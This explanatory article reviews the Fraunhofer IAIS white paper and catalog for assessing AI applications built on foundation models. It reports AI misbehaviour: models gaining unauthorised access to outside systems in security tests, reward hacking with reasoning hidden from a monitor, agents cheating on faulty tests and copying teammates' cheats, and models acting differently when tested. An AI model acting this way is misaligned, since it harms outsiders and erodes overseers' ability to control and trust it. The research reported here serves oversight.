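# The Fraunhofer IAIS white paper on developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models

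## The assessment method before foundation models, 2019 to 2023

*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), by Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, is a white paper on how to test software that contains a large, general-purpose AI model. Its nine authors work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS), an applied research institute in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. The institute published the German edition in January 2024 and an English translation in April, with support from the economics ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The paper's thesis is that developers can show that a particular AI application is trustworthy, but nobody can show this for a foundation model in general. Trustworthiness here means that the risks peculiar to AI, such as wrong answers and discrimination, are under control to the degree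 that the application's purpose demands.

The method behind the white paper predates it. In May 2019 the institute and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cyber-security authority, announced a plan for a catalog that testing organisations could use to judge AI applications. Their press release, *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog* (2019), gave early 2020 as the publication date, but the catalog came out in 2021. The working group included lawyers from Cologne and philosophers from Bonn.

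By then the work had grown into a larger project, Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI"), which Fraunhofer IAIS coordinates and the state ministry funds. It aims to develop and standardise test criteria, methods and tools so that different testers can reach comparable verdicts. According to *Certified AI*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, the project started in March 2021 and was due to end in February 2026, since extended to December 2026. DIN is a partner, as are the universities of Cologne and Bonn and RWTH Aachen. The BSI is an associated partner, alongside about 25 organisations from telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade.

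### The AI Assessment Catalog

The AI Assessment Catalog, by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, appeared as *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz* and runs to more than 160 pages. An English edition, *Guideline for Designing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, followed in February 2023. The catalog is intended for developers building an application and for assessors examining one.

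The catalog contains almost no pass marks because the score a system needs depends on its use. For example, engineers often rate machine translation by its BLEU score, which measures agreement with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German standardisation roadmap that suggests a minimum of 35 for social media posts and 45 for doctors' letters, even though the same software could translate both. Nobody could list pass marks for every use of AI, so the catalog gives assessors a procedure for setting them for the application they are assessing.

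The assessment always covers an AI application rather than a model alone. The catalog defines an AI application as a mapping from inputs to outputs in a stated context of use, including the ordinary software around the model that affects the result. For a pedestrian detector in a self-driving car, a module that checks the detector's outputs for consistency is part of the application, while the route planner is part of the larger system.

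The procedure has two phases. In the top-down phase, assessors work from the purpose of the application to measurable targets. They begin with the protection requirement, a concept borrowed from the BSI's baseline scheme for IT security. For each of six dimensions of trustworthiness, they rate the harm a failure could do as low, medium or high. A low rating removes that dimension from the rest of the assessment. Reliability is the only dimension that can never be rated low, because if wrong outputs did no appreciable harm, a machine that produces random outputs could replace the application, and there would be nothing worth assessing.

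### One application through both phases

In the catalog's foreword, the state's economics minister reports successful pilot assessments with companies. But the institute also offers firms advice on applying the method, on its *AI Assessment Catalog* page, so a trial by outsiders is better evidence. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), researchers in Graz, applied the catalog to RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam photographs the face of a viewer standing in front of a screen, a small neural network labels the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the label determines how the film continues. The researchers defined the application narrowly, as the part that receives a centred image of a face and returns an emotion.

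The table gives the six dimensions with the protection requirements that Autischer and colleagues assigned.

| Dimension | What it covers | Rating for RIOT | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The application does not put people at an unjustified disadvantage | Medium | It processes faces, but has little effect on anyone's rights |
| Autonomy and control | People and machine share the task sensibly, and users have enough information and freedom to act | Medium | The film briefly influences what viewers perceive |
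| Transparency | Users and experts can follow how it works; experts can reproduce and explain results | Low | Opacity barely affects safety or usefulness |
| Reliability | Outputs are correct, stable under small changes of input, and carry a realistic estimate of uncertainty | Medium | A wrong label spoils the experience but does no major harm |
| Safety and security | Malfunctions do not injure people or damage property, and attackers cannot manipulate the application | Low | There is no risk of injury or large financial loss |
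| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets stay confidential | Medium | It uses live images of faces, though not especially sensitive data |

These ratings are judgements, and another assessor might well have been stricter about the faces. They are also separate from legal categories. The EU AI Act treats facial emotion recognition as high-risk, but nothing in the table is rated above medium, because the catalog's ratings measure how much damage this particular installation could do.

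Four dimensions were rated medium, which qualified them for the next step, the risk analysis. To keep the work manageable, the researchers analyzed only two, reliability and fairness. In this step the assessor splits each dimension into risk areas, groups of related risks that call for similar countermeasures. Reliability has five: errors on ordinary inputs, errors on noisy or manipulated inputs, failure to catch inputs the application was not meant to handle, poor estimates of uncertainty, and decline over time as the model or the world changes. How serious each risk is depends on the context. Poretschkin and colleagues compare two programs that read handwriting. Mistakes are tolerable in a program that suggests how to complete a word, but much less so in one that verifies signatures on contracts.

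For every relevant risk, the assessor then writes down a target and criteria for checking whether it is met. The target states the conditions under which the remaining risk is acceptable. The criteria should be quantitative where possible but may be qualitative where no metric fits. The assessor has to justify the choice of metric and the range that counts as a pass.

After the top-down phase, the bottom-up phase moves from evidence to verdict. Developers document what they have done about each risk under four headings: the data, the development of the AI component, the surrounding software (the "embedding"), and operation. Depending on the measure, the evidence is a written explanation, a test report that includes the test data and set-up, or a description of a process that staff will follow once the application is running. Assessors then judge whether the measures meet the criteria in each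 risk area, weigh the remaining gaps for each dimension, and finally look for trade-offs across all the dimensions. For example, more openness about a model can help attackers. An unmet criterion does not automatically mean failure, but assessors must record it and take it into account in the final judgement.

RIOT did not pass the assessment. On reliability, the Graz researchers found that it performed well enough for its purpose, but that its documentation was incomplete and its robustness had not been tested enough. It did worse on fairness because the developers had defined no fairness metrics and no groups to compare. Nobody maintained the emotion-recognition software any more, so the researchers had no team to send the list of defects to.

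The researchers then took on the development team's role. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the network, found that the data lacked the demographic information needed for a fairness test, and switched to adapted datasets that included it. The improved version was more accurate and met the criteria in both dimensions. Because the researchers were assessing a system they had built themselves, that verdict matters less than the repairs, which fixed specific defects the catalog had led them to. They reported in 2025 that the catalog was cumbersome and slow to use, and concluded in 2026 that it is good preparation for legal compliance but not proof of it.

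### Foundation models and how developers build on them

The catalog was written for systems such as a network that sorts faces into four emotions. It assumes one AI component per application and does not cover how several different models interact. It describes the input to generative models as usually random numbers and of secondary importance, but within two years people were typing instructions into ChatGPT.

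A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Mock and colleagues contrast it with supervised learning, which approximates a function f that nobody can write as a program, such as the one that maps recorded speech to text. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts a model f̂ until the total error |f − f̂| on those examples is as small as possible. People usually have to produce the labels by hand, which limits the amount of data. Self-supervised learning avoids this by taking the labels from the data themselves. For example, if a word is deleted from a sentence, the deleted word is the label. Training can then use as much text or as many images as the developer can gather. The models that Mock and colleagues considered had between 100 billion and more than 500 billion parameters,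 the internal numbers that training adjusts, compared with fewer than 16,000 in RIOT's network.

During training the model also learns to turn each input into an embedding, a list of typically at least 512 numbers, so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model does this for instructions too. The instruction "Translate from German to English" and the sentence to be translated are in the same string of text, with no formal separation between them. Both get embeddings, and the most plausible continuation of the two together is the translation.

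The white paper surveys ways to build on such a model, roughly in order of how much additional data they need, from least to most. Developers can combine these methods.

The simplest way to prompt a foundation model is without examples, such as "How old was Albert Einstein?" This is known as zero-shot prompting, and it also works for images. CLIP, a model trained to match captions with images, can sort photographs by comparing the embedding of each photo with those of "A picture of a dog" and "A picture of a cat" and choosing the nearer one. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the prompt, as in "dog => chien, cheese =>", to which the model should reply "fromage". The examples can also include intermediate reasoning steps, which tends to improve answers to arithmetic problems. Prompting does not change the model. Because results depend heavily on the exact wording, developers who need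 no training data still need labelled test data to find out whether a prompt is good enough.

With more labelled data, a developer can train a small model on the embeddings. To tell dogs from cats and houses, the developer gives a simple classifier CLIP's embeddings of labelled photos instead of the photos themselves. According to Mock and colleagues, this cuts the data needed and the size of the classifier by orders of magnitude compared with training an image network from scratch, without reducing accuracy on large test sets. Fine-tuning changes the foundation model's own parameters. A developer might take a network that recognises everyday objects and continue its training on labelled images from one factory. Model providers, the organisations that develop foundation models and offer them to others, use the same technique to make their models follow instructions.

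The last two methods, grounding and plugins, operate while the application is running. In grounding, the application looks up information and adds it to the prompt before calling the model. For example, a customer-service program might fetch the relevant page of a manual. The developer's code determines what to look up. With plugins, the model itself generates the call, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text. A plugin can also take actions, such as sending an email. Mock and colleagues note that developers can build "autonomous agents" with plugins, and that ChatGPT gained more than 900 plugins in the six months after their introduction.

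### What became harder

Mock and colleagues identify three difficulties in assessing AI that foundation models made worse. One is the range of possible inputs. Car engineers describe the conditions under which an automated vehicle has to work, called its operational design domain, and search them systematically for weak points. An assessor can do something similar for RIOT, whose inputs are centred images of faces. Mock and colleagues consider such a description practically impossible for a model that accepts any text. Developers instead compare foundation models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Benchmarks show which model does better on a type of task, but not where a given model will fail.

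Foundation models also lack a specific context of use. The same language model may draft a speech or summarise a medical file, so the catalog's opening question, how much harm a failure could do, can't be answered until somebody says what the system is for. Lawmakers met this problem while they were finishing the EU AI Act, and debated whether to class all foundation models as high-risk.

Foundation models also make the supply chain harder to assess. AI applications have long contained bought-in parts, such as services that read text from scanned pages, and assessors already struggled with parts they could not inspect. A foundation model is far more complex than a text reader, and many services may depend on the same one. Two of the catalog's four headings for evidence are the data and the development of the AI component, and for a bought-in foundation model, the provider holds most of that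 evidence. Given the market power of these companies, Mock and colleagues expect them to answer questions about the model itself only under pressure from regulators or customers. They are more worried about the services built on top, which are so quick and easy to make that developers may skip quality assurance.

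## The 2024 white paper on risks, and why it assesses applications and not models

The white paper groups the risks that a foundation model brings into an application under the catalog's six dimensions of trustworthiness. Most of these risks arise because providers train the models on more data than anybody can check, to produce plausible continuations, and with no particular use in mind. Mock and colleagues also see clear benefits in the dimensions of transparency, reliability and data protection. Their examples date from 2021 to 2023, and some of the risks and benefits look different by the end of 2026.

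### What a foundation model adds to each dimension

Unfairness enters through the training data. The developer of a small classifier can inspect and balance the examples, but a foundation model picks up many of the imbalances in its training data. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, produced anti-Muslim completions. The company's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly men for "CEO" and "heroic firefighter" until OpenAI took countermeasures. Although providers disclose such defects and filter outputs, Mock and colleagues think a foundation model is more likely to worsen an application's fairness problems than to reduce them.

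Under autonomy and control, the risks come mainly from how people respond to the models. Language models write confidently whether or not the content is right, which encourages blind trust, and their human-like manner can make users emotionally dependent. People who leave a task such as translation to a model may lose the skill.

The table also lists "autonomous agents that develop unexpectedly" without an example, but there are now several. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case in August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the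 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This time the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. In all these tests the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general releases.

The discussion of autonomy also includes a remark on human extinction that is ambiguous in the English translation. Mock and colleagues consider upheaval in the world of work and deliberate misinformation more concrete than the "risk of extinction from AI", the subject of a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The English edition adds that all well-known manufacturers "explicitly refuse to accept" this risk, which a reader could take to mean that the companies deny it exists. In the German original, *Vertrauenswürdige KI-Anwendungen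 mit Foundation-Modellen entwickeln* (2024), the phrase is "explizit nicht eingehen wollen", meaning that they explicitly do not want to run the risk. The German wording fits the facts better, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. The remark is about the companies' intentions and isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

Foundation models make transparency harder because they are even larger than earlier neural networks, and because people often can't tell that a machine produced a text or picture. However, a language model can give a reason or a source with its answer, and a prompt that asks for intermediate steps gives the user something to check. Mock and colleagues also see potential in systematically searching the embeddings for explanations. They warn that the model may invent an explanation, since it is also generated output. Later experiments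 support this warning. In one from 2025 by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid describes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a monitor checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and trained hard against it, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid the intention.

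The reliability entries start with hallucinations, which are false statements that sound right. They are most dangerous where only an expert would notice them. In 2023, for example, a New York court sanctioned lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Answers can also change with the word order of the question, and a model's knowledge ends with its training data. However, Mock and colleagues note that foundation models give more accurate and robust results on many tasks. Grounding can supply current information, but each external system adds another possible source of failure.

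The white paper also lists faulty program code as a reliability risk, and relies on testing to address it. A software team should test code from a foundation model like any other code, and passing the tests justifies confidence in it. This assumes that code that passes the tests also does the job they are meant to check. In a form of reward hacking, coding agents sometimes write programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers but may be useless for anything else.

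Many established security measures still apply because they protect the software around the model. But anyone who can place text on the web may be able to plant material in the training data ("data poisoning"). Users can also manipulate a model through its input, for instance by asking it to answer as a character who ignores the filters. Such attacks are hard to screen out because instructions and data arrive in the same text. Criminals can use the same models for deepfakes, personalised fraud and malicious code. People also give more capable models more responsible tasks, so accidents have more serious consequences.

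The central problem in data protection is memorisation. Attackers have used systematic queries to extract sensitive training data from models, and models can reproduce copyrighted passages. But a developer who starts from a trained model often needs less confidential data of their own.

### Whether the models keep learning

Mock and colleagues say that some of the security and data protection risks also arise because foundation models "often continue to learn during operation". This is misleading as a description of a model in use, and it is not a translation error, since the German edition makes the same claim. Their own chapter on prompting calls "few-shot learning" a poor name because no training takes place. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Auditing large language models* that once developers have fixed a model, it uses new inputs to make predictions but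 does not update.

Much of what looks like learning comes from text that the model receives again. Earlier messages in a conversation influence later answers, and an application can store notes about a user and add them to future prompts. Deleting the text removes the influence. Vaid measured a similar effect in coding agents with fixed parameters. Of the agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully on one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

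A customer's secret enters the model's parameters only if the model provider collects conversations and trains a later version on them. A stranger might then extract the secret, and nobody can easily delete it. The data protection risk therefore depends on what the model provider does with users' inputs. An application provider needs to know whether the model provider trains on them. It also needs to know whether the model provider can replace the model without notice, because earlier test results may not hold for the new version.

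### Three arguments for assessing the application

Providers try to reduce these risks with fine-tuning and filters. Mock and colleagues welcome this but give three reasons why it can't establish that a foundation model is trustworthy in general.

The white paper first argues that an assessment of a foundation model could never be complete. Nobody can prove mathematically that an AI application is trustworthy, so an assessor builds a structured case from individual results, which together have to be sufficient for the claim. No collection of results would be sufficient for a foundation model, because it can perform an open-ended number of tasks in an unlimited number of domains. The German heading for this argument is "Mangelnde Prüfbarkeit" (lack of testability). The English heading, "Inherent incompleteness of the assessment", is more exact, because assessors can test a foundation model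 but can never finish testing it.

The second argument is that trade-offs between dimensions can be settled only for a particular application, or at least a class of applications. A highly accurate application may reproduce unfairness in the real data or be too complex to explain, and how much accuracy to give up for fairness depends on what the application is for. A foundation model has no such purpose, so there is no basis for weighing one dimension against another.

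Finally, the same function can carry different risks in different applications. A homeowner might use a program that recognises people in camera images to switch on a porch light for people but not for dogs and cats, to save energy. The German research project safe.TrAIn aims to use person recognition in driverless regional trains. If the program misses somebody at the front door, the light stays off, but the same error on a railway line could kill. An assessor therefore cannot determine an acceptable error rate from the function alone.

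### The case for assessing the model

Mökander and colleagues, whose article the white paper lists among promising approaches to assessment, had already rejected the view that audits belong at the application level, calling it a "false dichotomy". They argue that supply chains can have checks at several stages, that providers are responsible for foreseeable risks at the stages they control, and that some problems, such as the sourcing of training data, are easier to deal with upstream. They therefore propose auditing the provider's governance, the model before release, and each application. The results of each audit feed into the others, so application developers can learn from a model audit about limitations they would otherwise have to discover themselves.

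The argument has become stronger as models have become more capable. If a model can break into computer networks, that ability is present in every application built on it, even if a filter usually blocks it. The same is true of misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of the model's developers or users. A company that builds a customer-service program on such a model did not create these properties and may be unable to find them.

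One obstacle to assessing a model is limited access. Mökander and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for auditors. Some see only public information, some can examine the model itself, and some see everything the developer sees, including training data and internal processes. A company that rents a model over the internet can query it, but otherwise has little more than the lowest level of access. Another obstacle is that rare behaviour is hard to find. To look for more cases like its four security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no others as serious. An ordinary application provider would not have those transcripts and could not search on that scale.

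A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of a model-level assessment, and it lists this problem among its limitations, along with forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts. The report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low because Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

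METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind Anthropic's conclusion would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

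Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and it rests entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked it. Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

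Outsiders can assess a foundation model, but they can't currently do it with much confidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

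### Which of the three arguments survive

The application provider would still have work to do even if Anthropic's report were much better. An employer cannot tell from a low risk of catastrophe whether a program that summarises job applications will invent qualifications. A fair model does not guarantee a fair application either. Mock and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steed and colleagues to show that biased fine-tuning data can introduce discrimination by itself. The incidents in the security tests also depended on the set-up, including open internet connections and missing safeguards.

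The argument from incomplete evidence is only partly right. It rules out the claim that a model is trustworthy for everything, but a model-level assessment need not claim that. Anthropic argues in its report for a much narrower conclusion, using the kind of structured case that the white paper describes. Showing that a model has a problem takes even less evidence, and nine runs were enough to show that Mythos 5 could overstep its task. The argument also applies to some applications, such as a general-purpose chatbot, which has a stated use but can never be fully tested because its users may type anything.

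The argument from trade-offs holds where users may reasonably want different balances between properties, as a hospital and a games company might with accuracy and explainability. But neither would accept a model that secretly sabotages its work in return for better accuracy, and an assessor can count such sabotage as a defect without knowing the application. Model providers also settle some trade-offs during training, such as how readily a model refuses requests. The application provider can then only check whether the result suits its purpose.

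The porch light and train examples hold up best, though agents complicate the argument. A program that can only switch a lamp can do little damage however badly it fails, so its purpose is a good guide to the risk. The UK security test was meant to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it affected outsiders. An assessor therefore has to rate an agent's possible harm by what it can reach as well as by its purpose, which the catalog's protection requirement allows.

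Together, the arguments support the white paper's thesis that nobody can certify a foundation model as trustworthy in general, but they do not show that assessing the application is enough. Mock and colleagues don't quite claim that it is, because their introduction calls for examining both the model and the service built on it. However, their method deals almost entirely with the service.

### When agents work together

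An application that passes its tests when run alone may behave differently among other AI systems. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied this in November 2026 with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete and forbade writing code to get around a test. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to make the faulty test pass.

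Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when it was left out.

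Examples had a larger effect. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It reached only 12% where honest agents posted warnings.

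This is good evidence for the white paper's emphasis on context, since the same model with the same parameters cheated rarely in one setting and almost always in another. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

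The experiments cover only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating did not always spread, and when the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The rates therefore don't predict how agents will behave in ordinary use, but they do show that testing one agent can give a badly wrong picture of how a team will behave.

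A company that runs the whole team can treat the team as the application. The catalog assumed a single AI component, but an assessor can also include the shared record and the rule for accepting work. This approach fits Vaid's recommendations to accept code only after it has passed tests the agents can't see, and to let warnings reach the team before acceptance. The approach is harder to apply when agents from different companies share a code repository, because no application provider controls the other companies' agents, so none can test the whole arrangement.

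## The six-step procedure and its use since 2024

Developers who want to show that an application is trustworthy have to plan to do so from the start. Mock and colleagues divide the work into six steps, which build the catalog's assessment into ordinary software development.

| Step | What developers start with | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target function and application domain | An idea for a product | A specification of the task and the permitted inputs |
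| Analyse risks and choose metrics | The specification and the intended use | A list of risks, with metrics and target values |
| Select a foundation model | The targets and public information about models | A choice of model and a list of weaknesses to deal with |
| Select data | The specification and the targets | Data for adapting the model, if needed, and labelled test data |
| Develop and test | The model, the data and the targets | The application, with test results as evidence |
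| Monitor in operation | The application and its tests | New test results, and repairs where they are needed |

One example from Mock and colleagues is software that sorts job applications and extracts the important information. They discuss it only under risk analysis, so the details below for the other steps are illustrative.

### Defining the task

The target function is the task, stated precisely enough to test. The job software might take one person's documents and return a job category and a list of qualifications. Borderline cases make this difficult. Mock and colleagues ask whether a pedestrian detector has to recognise someone when only a hand is visible at the edge of the image, or when the person is more than a hundred metres away. The job software's developers would have to decide whether an internship counts as practical experience, and what the program should return if an applicant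 mentions no certificates. Otherwise two testers could disagree about whether an output is correct.

The application domain is the range of inputs on which the application is meant to work. In an example that Mock and colleagues take from research on language models, a text describes people flipping a coin, and the model has to work out whether heads or tails is on top. The domain contains only texts with at most two flips. Tests on texts with three flips therefore don't show whether the application does its job, although a good application would detect that such a text is outside the domain.

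The example shows that an application can have a clear boundary even if the model inside it accepts any text. But job applications have no feature as easy to count as coin flips. Even if the developers restricted the software to typed documents in German or English for office jobs, they would still have to decide what to do with a portfolio of mostly pictures.

### Minimum targets and weighted sums

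The risk analysis follows the catalog's top-down phase. Mock and colleagues name three concerns for the job software. It must treat applicants fairly, keep their data from outsiders, and not invent a certificate when a recruiter asks about one that isn't in the documents. The developers then need a metric for each concern. They could compare error rates between groups of applicants, count how many attempts to extract another person's data fail, and check what share of the listed qualifications appears in the documents.

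Improving one score can lower another. For example, Mock and colleagues note that penalising a model for memorising sensitive data can make it perform worse. They describe two ways of setting requirements, which can lead to different decisions. In their summary of the catalog, the targets are minimums that an application must reach, but in their discussion of metrics, they write that the trade-offs ultimately result in "a weighted sum of different trustworthiness metrics", with weights that depend on the application's risks.

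Suppose the developers are comparing two models for the job software. The scores and weights in this table are invented, and 1 is the best possible score.

| Metric | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Data protection | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.875 | 0.865 |

Model A has the higher total, but a minimum of 0.80 on each metric rules it out. Its lead of 0.10 in both fairness and accuracy adds 0.07 to the total, while its deficit of 0.20 in data protection subtracts 0.06. The ranking is also sensitive to the weights. If data protection has weight d and the other two metrics share the rest, A leads by 0.10(1 − d) − 0.20d, or 0.10 − 0.30d. Model B therefore has the higher total if data protection gets more than a third of the weight, and nobody can measure whether the right weight is 0.30 or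 0.35.

A weighted sum also assumes that good results in one area make up for bad results in another, but the software's accuracy about other people does not help an applicant whose data leaked. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) contains a similar warning about merging several metrics even within one dimension. Like a course grade, the merged score is convenient but can hide critical information.

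The two approaches are compatible if developers apply the minimums first and use the weights only to rank the models that pass. Mock and colleagues don't state this order, but it makes sense of both passages, because a minimum would not be binding if other scores could offset it. The minimums leave some room for judgement, since Poretschkin and colleagues do not treat every unmet criterion as a failure.

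Developers should also record their weights, preferably before they see any scores, so they can't choose weights to suit a favourite model. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a paper on the EU AI Act, accepts that weights depend on the context and the designer. It argues that providers should declare and justify them in a standard format, so oversight bodies can compare providers and track changes over time.

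### Choosing a model from public scores

Once the developers have targets, they can look for a suitable model. Mock and colleagues recommend public benchmarks for this, sorted by task and by what they measure. Their table of common benchmarks includes MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. BBQ tests for social bias. For an overall view, they suggest frameworks such as Stanford University's HELM, which runs many tests on many models.

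Most of the tests that Mock and colleagues recommend are now out of date. Models overtook the human baseline on GLUE in 2019 and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2021, so both were out of date before the white paper appeared. During 2024 the leading models reached about 90% on MMLU and more than 95% on GSM8K. At that level, faulty questions can affect scores as much as real differences between models. The TruthfulQA questions have been public since 2021, so a model's training data may have included the answers. These tests can still identify a weak model, but they barely separate the strongest ones. HELM is still more useful than the others because it is a framework, and its maintainers have added harder tests.

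Mock and colleagues thought that a model's tendency to hallucinate was fairly easy to quantify, but recent figures depend heavily on the measure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort, on the firm's AA-Omniscience test.

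These differences are large enough to help the developers of the job software, which must report when a certificate is missing. If they choose a model that often guesses, they should test this behaviour especially thoroughly. But the rate does not measure how often a model is wrong overall. For example, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 5 of the other 10 has a rate of 50% and gives 5 wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses on 6 of the other 60 has a rate of 10% but gives 6 wrong answers.

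The test also covers facts that a model learned in training, whereas the job software puts the applicant's documents into the prompt. A model that guesses about obscure facts might still copy qualifications from a CV reliably. A company can therefore use public scores to draw up a shortlist, but it has to test the models on its own documents to make the final choice.

### Data, development and operation

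The test data have to cover the application domain. Mock and colleagues point out that a pedestrian detector could get an almost perfect but worthless score on pictures without pedestrians. The job software would have the same problem if every applicant in the test data had listed their certificates, because the test would not show whether the model invents certificates when none are listed. The developers need applications with missing information. To test fairness, they could also include pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

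Checking coverage is fairly easy for data in tables but laborious for texts and images, where somebody has to label the relevant features by hand. Mock and colleagues suggest using foundation models to generate some of the test cases. For the job software, this would reduce the need for real people's documents. But generated CVs may be tidier than real ones, so good results on them would need to be confirmed on at least some real job applications.

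Developers start testing while they are still writing prompts or fine-tuning the model, so that they find weaknesses early. They can also add filters and fixed rules around the model. For instance, the job software could drop any certificate that it cannot match to a passage in the documents. The developers then test the complete application against the targets. Mock and colleagues warn that general benchmarks are not enough for specialised tasks. A model that summarises news well may do badly on legal texts or calls for tender, where readers need background knowledge to see what matters.

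Tests before release are not enough either, because the model learned from old data and the world changes. Mock and colleagues want developers to plan which tests they will run during operation and how they will respond to the results. This matters most when an application relies on outside systems whose future behaviour nobody can guarantee. The job software might have to handle a new type of qualification, or applicants might start hiding instructions to the model in their CVs. If the model provider releases a new version, the company should repeat all its tests before switching.

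### Before and after figures for the emotion recogniser

Mock and colleagues report no trial of their procedure. The closest evidence comes from uses of the catalog on which the procedure is based. For example, the emotion recogniser from the film installation RIOT failed its assessment in 2025, then met the criteria for reliability and fairness after researchers in Graz rebuilt it.

The original documentation reported the network's accuracy but not its confidence. When Autischer and colleagues tested their reconstruction, it was right about 54% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 27%, when an even split between four emotions would give 25%. They also measured entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its confidence evenly over all the options. The network's entropy was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.386 for four options. Its confidence was therefore spread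 almost evenly across the four emotions, which the accuracy figures could not have shown.

This is a problem for an assessment method that relies on documents. In their first study, Autischer and colleagues observed that the catalog never calls for a direct examination of the code. This can help a company that wants to keep its software secret, but it also means assessors depend on the developers having measured the right things. The researchers found the catalog thorough, but some of its questions were nearly duplicates, and it gave little guidance on how to answer them. They thought a shorter catalog from five European public audit offices might be faster to use, though it would require more expertise.

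The improved network reached 68.19% accuracy, above the required minimum of 60%. The researchers had also changed the data, so the gain of 14 percentage points is not based on a strict comparison. Average confidence rose to 78.7%, which they counted as an improvement. But if this figure covers all the test images, confidence exceeds accuracy by about ten points, which counts against the network's reliability.

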